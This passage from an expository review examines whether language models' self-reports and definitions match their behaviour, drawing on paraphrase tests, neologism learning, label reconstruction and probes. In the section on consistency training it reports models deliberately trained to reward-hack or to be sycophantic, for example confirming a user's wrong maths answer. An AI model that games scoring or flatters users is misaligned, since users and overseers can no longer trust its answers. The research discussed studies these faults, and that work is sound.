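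Rhodes has better evidence from 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit. GPT-4o went from the strictest model to the most lenient, calling 62 of these rules decidable, compared with 48 for Llama. It called 71% of the rules that needed judgement decidable, compared with only 1% of such conditions in the regulatory text. A fixed standard wouldn't change like this. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules looked mechanical because they named data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". If GPT-4o was judging rules by how they looked, that would be a real error, although the 71% comes from only 24 rules.

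The reversals under rewording show that a single label for a borderline item is unreliable. They don't show that the model's concept is wrong, because any model could label an item near its dividing line either way. A comparison with people would help. One person labelled 53 whole FINRA rules, and the models again agreed poorly with one another (kappa of 0.34 to 0.48), though this time they all leaned towards "judgment". But one person's labels can't show how often people would disagree, or how often rewording would change someone's answer.

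Rhodes accepts that some items have no right answer, and adds that a model's confident label is meaningless for those items. That is a good reason not to rely on the labels, but it doesn't show that most of the disagreement was error.

### Reports that change when the task doesn't

A tester can also keep the question the same and change its context. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data that would pass validation. The task was impossible because a program rejected every submission, giving a new error each time. With each action, the model had to describe its "current processing state" and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

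In half of the 80 main runs, the models could use a tool described as clearing internal caches and restoring a neutral state. In the other half, they could use a tool that checked the system's status. Neither tool affected the task. Szeider compared each model's rating when it used the tool with its rating on the next action.

| Model | Change after reset tool | Change after status tool | Estimated effect of framing |
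|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.27 (p = 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.24 (p = 0.03) |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −0.77 (p = 0.05) |

Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after a model used the reset tool. Using the status tool as a baseline, Szeider estimates the effect of the framing at 0.87 points. GPT-5.1's result could be due to chance. Its ratings also averaged only about 2 before it used the reset tool, so they had little room to fall. Opus used the status tool only 10 times and Gemini only 11, so their baselines are rough.

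Szeider kept the task the same, but the models read different text, so their activations differed and their internal state may have too. Szeider compares this to a placebo, because a patient who feels better after a sugar pill may be reporting her pain accurately. The models had also read that their processing state had been reset, so they could reasonably, though mistakenly, have inferred that their strain had fallen.

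Extra runs weaken this defence. The instructions told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the reset tool, although they had made no progress. Opus never used the tool in these runs, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider's experiment was about reports of strain, so it doesn't show that a model's definitions would shift in the same way. But a tester could adapt the design by falsely telling the screening model that engineers have just improved its understanding of harm, then asking it to define harm. In separate conversations with the same false announcement, she could ask it to classify messages. If the definition changes in substance but the verdicts don't, at least one of the model's two definitions misdescribes the concept it uses.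 If both change together, the definition may accurately describe a concept that depends on context. Szeider had no separate measure of strain, so the experiment couldn't show whether any strain changed along with the reports.

### Passing the test with the wrong concept

A model that calls every message harmless will never contradict itself. Rhodes thinks GPT-4o seemed fairly stable under paraphrases for a similar reason, since it labelled most conditions "judgment" however they were worded. A tester should therefore include clear cases for each possible answer and report how often the model gives each one.

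Rewording the message might expose a rule about violent words, though rewording the question can't. If the tester replaces "I'll kill you" with "You won't live to see Friday", a model with the human concept should flag both, but one that looks for violent words may miss the second. This test works only because the mistake is about vocabulary. A model that counted only bodily injury as harm would let through every version of the letter to the widow.

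Rhodes also found that models can agree more without becoming much more accurate. Longer instructions with worked examples reduced the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed from 65% to 34%. Across the AI Act and FINRA conditions, the models now agreed on 71 that they had previously disagreed on, and their shared answer was correct for 58% of these. Always answering "decidable" would have scored 75%. When Rhodes used a different set of equally correct examples, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 76%. The correct answers came from another model, so these figures are rough, but the agreement evidently depended on which examples the prompt contained.

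In another experiment, Rhodes had a model extract the same facts from a set of records five times, to test whether less stable readings would reveal which conditions needed judgement. This method did no better than chance on the 20 conditions tested, because the model usually gave the same reading every time, whether or not a condition needed judgement. Likewise, some models rarely contradicted their own examples of concepts such as haiku but still misclassified other examples. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, therefore prefer to test whether a second model can reconstruct a rule from the first model's labels.

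Some rewordings change a question's meaning, and the false alarms they cause are hard to avoid completely. When Faghih and colleagues had people check their pairs of questions, the people judged that 2–8% of the pairs didn't ask the same thing. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one that does. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't alter their conclusions, but their questions had definite answers. For a concept like harm, a tester can keep the word "harmful" and change only the words around it, as Rhodes's templates did. This avoids near-synonyms such as "hurt", but the tester won't learn whether the model treats synonyms alike.

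### Training models to be consistent

Developers could train a model to pass paraphrase tests, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should train for consistency more generally. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly penalise a model for giving conflicting answers to related questions. Pres and colleagues would add a score, φ, for groups of answers. For paraphrases, φ is −1 if two questions mean the same but the answers differ, and 0 otherwise. One way to train is then to maximise

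ordinary training score + λ × average φ,

where λ sets how much consistency matters.

The same method applies to self-reports if φ measures whether a model's description of its behaviour matches what it does. Developers can then change either one to match the other. Changing the description would give the screening model an odd but accurate definition of harm, while changing the behaviour would give it sound verdicts. Training only on rewordings of the question would do neither, because the rule about violent words already passes that test.

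Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, which is one reason to keep the ordinary training score. They also accept that training for consistency could make models too rigid, and that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to have a fault. One method trains a model to answer a question containing a misleading cue the same way it answers the plain question. Another trains the model to have similar activations in both cases. The first method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 48.5 percentage points, and the second reduced it by 55.2.

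But the same methods increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points, though the 10-point rise was inconsistent across runs and could be chance. The sycophantic models would confirm a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to plain questions were often sycophantic already, so training spread the sycophancy to other questions. The effect also seems to depend on the starting model. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in basic Llama models, but had almost no effect on versions already trained to follow instructions.

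Africa and Mani also planted a fault more like the screening model's, by training models to associate a restaurant's rating with irrelevant details, such as whether the review mentioned "ambiance". Five of the seven methods train a model on answers it generated and then selected, revised or scored. These five methods reduced the fault in only half of the runs, as expected by chance.

Africa and Mani recommend testing models for faults both before and after consistency training. For the screening model, those tests should include boundary cases, because training it to give the same answer to every rewording would make its answers change less often even if it still flagged the surgeon.

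## Replacing a learned word with the model's own definition of it

If a model is right that "harmful" means "damaging to someone's wellbeing", then replacing the word with that phrase in a question should not change the model's verdict. But a model can take its definition of an ordinary word from human writing, even if it follows a different standard itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by teaching a model a word that nobody had defined, asking it what the word meant, and then replacing the word with its answer.

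### Adding one word to a frozen model

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, researchers add one token and train only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model frozen. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) first proposed this method, called neologism learning, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They noted that the model's output stays identical whenever the new word is absent. The training therefore can't have damaged the model's general ability to describe things. Such damage was one possible explanation for GPT-3's failure to state the rules it had learned.

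Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence, on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~flattery answer". The model receives the new word as a single embedding, so it has no access to the letters of "flattery". Each prompt came with a target answer that showed the behaviour and a default answer that didn't. Each word had 2,100 such examples, with no explanation of what the target answers had in common.

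Let a be the amount by which the new embedding has raised the log-probability of the target answer, and b the same for the default answer. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who tried the method on another small model, Mistral 7B, give a training objective that amounts to minimising

−log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa)

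where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term gets smaller as the target answer becomes more likely relative to the default one. The second gets smaller as the target answer becomes more likely than it was originally.

### Scoring a definition by its effects

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions to get its own definition of each word. The questions were three versions each of four requests: synonyms for the word, a description of the answers it calls for, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. The researchers wrote the opening of each reply so that Gemma would address the question. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the replies into one description.

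In plug-in evaluation, this description replaces the new word in the prompt, and Gemma answers 100 questions that weren't in the training set. If the description is right, it should change Gemma's behaviour as much as the word does. The score is the share of the gap closed between default and target behaviour:

(result − default) / (target − default)

One of the new words was meant to make Gemma overuse "like". By default, "like" made up 0.3% of the words in Gemma's answers, compared with 9.0% in the target answers. With the new word in the prompt, it made up 9.3%, closing (9.3 − 0.3) / (9.0 − 0.3) = 103% of the gap. With Gemma's own description in place of the new word, it made up only 3.1%, closing (3.1 − 0.3) / (9.0 − 0.3) = 32% of the gap.

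| Behaviour | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% ("detailed") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% ("exact") |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Overusing "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% ("ineffective") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
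| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions did almost as well as the words on average, while single synonyms did much worse. But the averages hide some of the differences between descriptions and words, because the description for wrong answers scored higher than its word and the one for "like" scored lower. Ignoring direction, a description's score differed from its word's by about 18 points on average, and "like" accounts for more than half of that. The description for long answers closed only 39% of the gap to the target, but it was a good replacement for its word, which closed 36%.

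Similar scores can also hide large differences. For short answers, the scores were 105% and 110%, but Gemma's answers averaged 54 words with the new word and 23 with the description. Both averages are so far below the default of 787 words that halving the length barely changes the score.

### What went wrong with "like"

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to describe the answers that the "like" word called for, it replied that they focused on individual elements or contained a single thought. The synonyms it gave were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of its twelve replies mentioned using "like" a lot, though many used it repeatedly. One began "Okay, so, like, I'm trying to explain why I'm, like, responding this way".

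The definition's effects in the plug-in test showed that this self-report was faulty, so nobody had to judge whether a focus on individual elements was a plausible meaning for the word.

Even the 32% may overstate the accuracy of Gemma's reports. Gemini's summary included an instruction to use fillers such as "like", along with others about a solitary and introspective tone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred the filler instruction from how Gemma wrote its replies, not from anything Gemma reported. Gemma's own synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap.

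A correct definition can still score low, because the model may be unable to follow it. When the researchers showed Gemma ten examples of answers that overused "like", instead of training a word, it closed only 13% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 83% with the same method. It would help to know how much of the gap Gemma closes when it is simply told to use "like" as much as possible. If that were also only a third, the low score would be little evidence that the definition was wrong. In this case, though, Gemma's replies show that it never gave the right definition.

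Park and colleagues tested plain instructions on Mistral. For answers under 50 words, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. So a description can have a stronger effect than the word it is supposed to define, and a tester should count that as a mismatch too. Park and colleagues also asked Mistral what its new words meant, but didn't put its answers into prompts in place of the words. Its synonyms for the child-friendly word were sensible ("childlike", "simple"), but it also made up words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand.

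### Whose description passed the test?

Gemini's role also casts doubt on some of the high scores. When asked three direct questions about what the flattering answers were like, Gemma once called them almost robotic and overly formal, and twice called them clever and playful. None of these descriptions describes flattery, though two of the replies also praised the user's question. Gemini's summary began with an instruction to compliment the user's intelligence, and it closed 100% of the gap. Gemini may simply have recognised the flattery in Gemma's replies.

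The same difficulty arose with the readers of the job application, whose reports were sometimes accurate but no better than an outsider's. Hewitt and colleagues reasonably present the score as a measure of all the useful information in the replies, but that isn't the same as the accuracy of Gemma's account of itself. To isolate the self-report, a tester could plug in Gemma's replies unedited. For an observer baseline, Gemini could write a second description from ordinary answers produced with the new word.

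The description for wrong answers has a different problem. It tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, whereas the target answers were factually wrong or badly flawed, so it gets the word's meaning wrong. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, is quite different from replying "purple". Another Gemini model graded the answers only for wrongness, from 1 to 10, and a random string is presumably about as wrong as an answer can be, which would explain the 127%.

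### An odd synonym that worked

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained to make it answer in one sentence. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" as the second synonym. Hewitt recalls in the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team first took this for a negative result.

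They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to each question, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The target answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the gap. Hewitt also thought "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence did, but did not measure this.

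Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on a model. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a third-party summary of the paper's later conference version, reports a fall from 29 sentences to 5.5 for GPT-5. It adds that GPT-5 occasionally mentioned "laconic", so the model may have read "lack" as a variant of that word. If the summary is right, the link between "lack" and short answers is easier for people to understand than it first seems.

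Gemma's results with other synonyms for one-sentence answers suggest that not every strange request makes a model answer briefly. Asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences and "citation" reduced it only to 37.1, while "statement" reduced it to 7.0. Anyone who tries enough odd synonyms will eventually find one that seems to work, but the result with Gemini makes chance a less likely explanation for "lack".

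So a report that looks mistaken to people can be at least partly accurate for the model. Suppose the screening model gave "loud" as a synonym for "harmful". A tester could ask it which messages are loud. If it picked the ones it had flagged as harmful, that would be a good clue that it was reacting to the vocabulary of those messages.

Most of the odd synonyms were less useful than "lack", and some may be left over from the start of training, when each new embedding is a copy of an existing word's embedding. The words for "like" and flattery both started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for one included "solitary" and "alone", and its synonyms for the other included "unique" and "individual". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training may have changed how these words affect an answer without removing all of their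 original meaning, so Gemma may have been partly defining the starting word.

### The same effect is not the same boundary

Plug-in evaluation compares averages, so a tester learns little from it about a concept that a model uses to sort cases. Suppose the screening model flags 5 of 100 messages when she asks which are harmful, and 5 when she asks which damage someone's wellbeing. The definition would get a perfect score even if the two sets had no messages in common, in which case the model would have given different verdicts on ten. To detect such differences, she has to compare the verdicts message by message and include boundary cases such as the surgeon's notes.

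The seven behaviours are mostly matters of style, so there was little to learn about boundaries. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five subtler concepts, such as references to islands or to payments. Most of these words steered Gemma well, but the plug-in scores cover only the simple behaviours.

A word's effect can also depend on the sentence around it. Hewitt and colleagues trained each word in a single sentence ("Give me a ~concept answer"). The five words they studied in more detail closed an average of 101% of the gap in that sentence, but 75% across a wider set of phrasings. Training the words on 16 sentence patterns, and for about ten times as long, raised the second average to 96%. A definition may therefore match a word in one sentence but not in another, even if the definition is accurate.

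The result also depends on which effect the tester measures. *We're talking past our models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector was supposed to make the model evil. The experimenter trained a new word on the steered answers, and Qwen described the word mostly in terms of existential dread. A prompt for answers that were "dreadful but not evil" then produced text whose activations matched the steering vector about as well as those of the steered answers did. But a judge model rated this text only 18.71 out of 100 for evil, compared with 80.21 for answers produced with the new word.

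Dread passes as a definition by one measure but fails badly by the other. The test was slightly unfair to Qwen, because its account had included a hint of evil that the prompt ruled out. The post concludes that the steering vector really stood for dread. One commenter more cautiously took the result mainly as a sign that steering vectors carry unintended meanings and that it is hard to train words that a model describes faithfully.

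### Larger models that sort well and define badly

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words on three much larger models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to control what models learn from harmful training data, but they also checked how the models interpreted the words. Their training included questions that required recognizing a trait, such as whether an answer contained it or which of two answers contained more of it.

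They chose this format after a pilot study on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When a word was trained only through requests like "Give me a ~concept answer", the model failed the recognition and comparison tests in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. When words were trained on questions, the models passed in 17 of 18 runs. Learning to produce a behaviour on request evidently didn't teach these models to use the word to sort examples, so a definition that reproduces such a word's effect on answers may not describe a standard for sorting.

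The larger models scored 0.93 to 1.00 on the recognition and comparison questions for every word except the one for harassment. The definitions were far worse. Africa and Holmes asked each model three questions about the meaning of a word that stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. They asked each question 30 times and had the model answer in one word.

| Model | Most common answers out of 90 |
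|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) |

Qwen's answers were partly right, since "careless" and "negligence" also came up three times each. Gemma's had nothing to do with danger. OLMo's look like definitions of "thing", the word whose embedding the new one started from and stayed close to throughout training. This supports the suspicion that some self-reports describe the starting word. All three models could sort examples by a concept almost perfectly while defining it poorly or not at all. One-word answers are a harsh test, though, since single synonyms also did much worse than full descriptions in the original study.

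A plug-in test that compared answers could have misjudged even Qwen's better synonyms. The new word, used alone as an instruction, made a reckless answer only about two to five times more likely relative to a safe one, whereas an English sentence describing the trait made it at least 50 times more likely. The instruction "Give a careless answer" also raised Qwen's danger score to 0.79 out of 1. On this test, "careless" would look like a poor match for the new word, even though it comes close to the trait that Qwen had learned to recognise. When a model uses a concept to sort examples, it makes more sense to plug the definition into the sorting question and check whether the verdict on each example stays the same.

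## Concepts that models fail to put into words

Some of the models that learned new words could sort examples by them almost perfectly but defined them badly. One possible reason is that a model has no way to put the concept into words. People have this problem too, and Wittgenstein asked why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee. A bad definition of such a concept wouldn't mean that the concept itself was flawed.

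Spangher and colleagues tested which concepts one model can convey to another in words. They used about 1,200 standards for judging texts such as jokes, stories, news pages and mathematical writing.

### Working back from labels to a definition

The test resembles a game in which one player points at objects and calls each one "red" or "blue" in a language the other player doesn't speak. The second player works out that the words refer to colour and shows this by using them to label new objects correctly.

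In the models' version, one model (the labeller) receives a definition, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and answers yes or no for each text. A second model (the reader) sees 30 of these texts with their labels but not the definition, and writes a guess at the definition. The labeller then applies both definitions to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of labels match.

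This reconstruction test ignores how similar the two definitions sound, because a reader can pick up vocabulary from the texts and write a definition that sounds right but sorts new texts wrongly. A multiple-choice version, in which the reader picked the definition from four options, was too easy to pass. When the labels were replaced with those of an unrelated rule, such as whether the text contained a digit, Llama-3.1-8B still picked the original definition 45% of the time, compared with 47% with the real labels and 25% expected from guessing. It was mostly choosing the definition that seemed most plausible for such texts, regardless of the labels.

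### Measuring the match in bits

Spangher and colleagues score the match by mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about another. Suppose that each definition gives equal numbers of yes and no labels, and that the two agree on a share q of the texts. The mutual information, in bits, is then

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Perfect agreement gives 1 bit of information, and 90% agreement gives 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits. Agreement of 50% gives none, because coin flips would do as well. Agreement of 10% also gives about 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows that the labels are usually reversed can correct them. In one check, reversed labels made up 8% of the results but only 1.3% of the information, so they had little effect on the total.

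Always giving the more common answer can raise percentage agreement, but it doesn't raise mutual information. If a labeller answers no for 95 of 100 texts, a definition that classifies every text as a no will match 95% of the labels but score zero bits. The score also can't exceed the information in the labels, which is 1 bit for a balanced set but only 0.61 bits when 15% of the labels are yes.

*Label Forensics* (2025) scores a description of what a classifier's label means differently. A language model reads sentences typical of the label, such as "What a wonderful day", and suggests a description, such as "joy". Another model then checks how many of the sentences imply the description. This check alone can't catch a description that is too broad, because joyful sentences also imply "emotion". Relabelling new texts can catch it, because "emotion" would also cover sad texts.

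A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that the reader found the intended definition. A labeller that ignored its definition and labelled every long text "yes" would be easy to reconstruct. Similarly, a model can give the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question.

### How little came through

The scores were low. In one check on 55 concepts, labels based on the readers' definitions gave an average of 0.052 bits of information about the original labels. If the labels were balanced, that would correspond to agreement on about 63% of texts. In a larger test on 449 concepts, with Llama-70B as both labeller and reader, the average was 0.043 bits. The original labels contained about 0.42 bits on average, so roughly a tenth of the information was recovered. For 121 of the concepts, Llama labelled every new text "no", so there was no information to recover.

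Some of this loss is unrelated to how hard a concept is to express. The researchers also planted rules that a few lines of code can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a reader with 1 billion parameters scored 0.51 at recovering these rules, and readers with 14 billion or more scored only about 0.80. These rules are easy to put into words, so either the readers failed to infer some of them or the labellers failed to apply them.

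A single concept's score is also too noisy to rely on. With Llama-70B, two runs of the same test can differ by about 0.055 bits by chance, which is more than the average score. Higher scores tended to go with fewer labelling errors among different wordings of one concept's definition, but hardly at all between different concepts. A tester who gets 0.03 bits for "harm" and 0.06 for "urgent" therefore can't conclude that harm is harder to express.

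The reconstruction test was harder to fool than the multiple-choice version. With Llama-3.1-8B as labeller, unrelated labels scored 0.013 bits and real ones scored 0.044. But the readers didn't discover the unrelated rules either. They wrote definitions about the subject of the texts and overlooked features such as length or digits. A second model that read the screening model's verdicts could make the same mistake by writing a sensible definition of harm without noticing that every flagged message contains violent words.

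### Searching for the best wording

A definition may fail to convey a concept only because it is badly worded. To look for better wordings, Spangher and colleagues collect short fragments of instructions, such as "no filler words" for concise writing. Some fragments come from models and others from GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. The search measures how much each fragment helps, adds the useful ones in order of benefit, and keeps the combination that scores best. It then drops any fragment that makes no difference and tries the rejected ones again.

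The researchers estimate how many fragments they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count species. If many fragments have turned up only once, plenty of others probably remain. With S different fragments found, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If a search finds 60 fragments, 20 of them once and 9 twice, the formula predicts 20 × 19 / (2 × 10) = 19 more fragments. The researchers then extend the curve of past improvements to estimate how much the missing fragments would add.

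The search beat GEPA on four of six standard benchmarks, by up to 14%. But it can only estimate the best wording among those it is likely to find. For one benchmark, the estimated number of fragments was 337 when a small model suggested them and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Most of the fragments were instructions for checking or scoring an answer rather than descriptions of what a concept means. Such instructions may improve the model's labels without giving anyone a better definition.

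### Three groups of concepts

To predict what stronger models might convey, the researchers tested 14 fairly old open-weight models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. They measured each model's capability, z, with 240 simple judgements that code can check. For each concept, they plotted the models' performance, y, against z and fitted both a straight line and a curve that levels off:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(z − z₀)))

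L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and z₀ is the midpoint. A concept counts as rising if the straight line fits better. If the curve fits better, the concept counts as bounded when L is clearly below the level that the strongest models reach on the planted rules, and as conveyable now otherwise.

| Group | Number of concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyable now | 321 | A joke ends with a surprise |
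| Rising, so perhaps conveyable by stronger models | 884 | A story's invented world is coherent |
| Apparently bounded | 65 | Comic voice |

Concepts in the first group more often involve a pattern in one part of a text, while those in the second more often involve the structure of the whole text. Of the bounded concepts, 23% concern identity or social groups, compared with 6% of the others. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain the more than three quarters of bounded concepts that concern other things, such as "data availability statements" and "clarity, simplicity, and precise language".

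Each y-value on the curves is how closely a model's labels agree with the other models' average labels. No reader has to reconstruct anything, so the curves don't measure what the names of the groups suggest. Spangher and colleagues describe the definitions behind the curves as the best that their search could find, but according to their appendix, the models used each concept's ordinary definition in four formats. These definitions are typically 17 to 19 words long. So a bounded concept is one where stronger models stop agreeing more closely about how to apply a short definition, and nobody has shown that a longer definition would fail.

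In the reconstruction test with Llama-70B, the bounded concepts scored 0.076 bits, well above the average of 0.043 for all 449 concepts. A matched set from the other two groups scored almost the same, at 0.078. This is evidence against the claim that models can't convey the bounded concepts.

### Does the extrapolation hold?

The prediction for the 884 rising concepts assumes that performance will keep improving in a straight line. This can't continue forever because agreement has a maximum, and the data don't show where these concepts will level off. When the researchers removed the strongest model and predicted its result, the median error was 0.062. Using the levelling curve for every concept reduced the error to 0.051, so some of the rising concepts may already be levelling off.

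The researchers also tested GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models. None of the 65 bounded concepts reached the level of the planted rules, and only one of 65 matched concepts from the other groups did. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the bounded concepts from the rest, although the researchers take the result for the bounded concepts as evidence that the limit is real.

GPT-5.6 applied the planted rules better than the strongest of the older models did, but it agreed less with the group's average labels. A model that understands a definition better than the group does will score lower because of it. The extrapolation therefore predicts how closely stronger models will agree with these 14 models, which is a poor guide to what the stronger models could put into words.

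It is also unclear which concepts belong in the bounded group. Two other ways of measuring the same models' capability gave 12 and 273 bounded concepts instead of 65. When the researchers split the texts in half and repeated the analysis on each half, only 15 of the original 65 were bounded in both.

### What people can agree on

Spangher and colleagues looked for published studies of how well people agree about the bounded concepts and found them for 37 of the 65. People agreed moderately or well (a coefficient of at least .40 on measures such as Cohen's kappa) on 28 concepts, which is 76% of the 37 and 43% of all 65. For example, annotators agreed on whom a dark-humour meme targets with a kappa of .72, while three comedians judging the originality of jokes reached only .19. Few of the studies measured exactly the concept that the models were tested on.

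The highest agreement came almost entirely from trained coders who followed a written codebook. They conveyed the concept to one another largely in words, but used far more than 17 words to do it. Ordinary readers agree much less about things like sarcasm and the target of a satire.

The other two groups had 679 concepts with a published study, and people also agreed poorly on 53% of those. So human agreement about a concept is a poor guide to how these models will do with it.

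### Wording, labeller, reader or text?

Examples should help if words are the main obstacle. The researchers added four to each of 449 definitions, two that the labeller had marked yes and two it had marked no. Scores rose by only about 0.006 bits with Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, and fell slightly with some smaller models. Examples clearly helped on 42 concepts with Qwen and 43 with Llama. Only four concepts were on both lists, about the number expected by chance if the lists were unrelated (42 × 43 / 449).

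In another version, the reader passed on all 30 labelled texts instead of writing a definition. With Llama-70B, this scored 0.036 bits, compared with 0.043 for written definitions. If the texts had contained information that the definitions left out, they should have scored higher, so putting the concept into words doesn't seem to account for most of the loss.

The labeller is sometimes the problem. Llama-70B called 130 of 148 jokes from Reddit absurdist. Llama and two Qwen models each wrote two absurdist examples and two non-absurdist ones, and each then labelled all four of its own examples absurdist. A reader can't learn much about absurdism from a model that applies the label to nearly everything. Random labelling doesn't explain the bounded group as a whole, though, because its labels were as stable across the four formats as those in the other groups.

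When the reader had 90 labelled texts instead of 30, Qwen2.5-14B's score on bounded concepts fell from 0.042 to 0.027 bits, and its score on matched concepts fell by a similar amount. This may be because a longer list is harder to use.

The test texts may explain many of the failures. Of the 65 bounded concepts, 41 are about humour, and the researchers had tested those on short Reddit jokes. One joke can't show a persona that a comedian has kept up for years. When they switched to longer humour pieces from the magazine McSweeney's, the bounded concepts gained 0.066 bits with Qwen2.5-14B, while matched concepts lost 0.007. Llama-70B showed a similar difference, although chance can't quite be ruled out. So models can probably convey many of these concepts when the texts contain them.

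*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes a related limit in artificial languages where the meaning of an utterance depends partly on context. The fewer bits of information an utterance carries about its meaning, the less accurately any program can recover that meaning from the utterance alone. If half of all speakers say "that's sick" as praise and the other half say it in disgust, nobody can interpret it with better than 50% accuracy without knowing who is speaking.

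Concepts tied to identity may have the same problem, because whether a joke mocks a community can depend on whose viewpoint the labeller takes. Spangher and colleagues haven't yet tested definitions that state a viewpoint. They also haven't given the reader boundary cases, which would test more fairly whether it can infer the concept.

### What a good or bad definition is worth

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the first definition, so it wasn't a self-report. A tester could test a self-report by combining plug-in evaluation with an observer baseline. The screening model would sort new messages twice, once by its own definition of harm and once by a definition that a second model had inferred from its verdicts. The tester would then compare both results with the screening model's ordinary verdicts. Repeating the procedure with a planted rule, such as "contains a question mark",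 would show how well it works for a concept that is easy to express.

If the second model's definition predicts the verdicts and the screening model's own doesn't, then the concept can be put into words and the screening model failed to do so. If neither predicts the verdicts, she can't tell whether the problem is the wording, the labels, the reader or the messages. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a score called "mutual predictability" that could narrow this down. The score is high when a model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept that the model understands, whether or not anyone can define it. High mutual predictability with a low reconstruction score would suggest that the problem is the wording.

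When a concept is hard to express, a poor definition is only weak evidence that the concept is strange. Suppose models give poor definitions for 80% of ordinary hard-to-express concepts and 90% of strange ones. If the tester initially thought both kinds equally likely, a poor definition would raise the probability that the concept is strange from 50% to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). She would learn more from how the model classifies borderline cases.

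A fluent definition of such a concept may still be wrong, because models write fluently whether or not they have found the right rule. Llama-70B's reconstructed definitions were typically more than 400 words long, and the longer ones worked no better than the shorter ones. The screening model could write just as much about what makes a joke demeaning to a community and still flag only jokes that contain violent words.

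## Comparing stated definitions with probes for truth and hate speech

A model that can't put a concept into words may still compute it. A probe looks for the concept in the model's activations, so it doesn't rely on anything the model writes. In the screening example, a probe would give the tester a third verdict on each message, alongside the model's answer and the verdict its stated definition implies. But probes make mistakes too, and some early probes for truth did worse than chance on sentences containing the word "not".

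### Fitting a probe

The tester starts with clear examples, such as a few hundred messages that everyone would call harmful and a few hundred that no one would. She runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole message. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produces a list of 4,096 numbers per message.

She then fits a linear probe to these lists. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the following form for truth, and it works equally well for harm:

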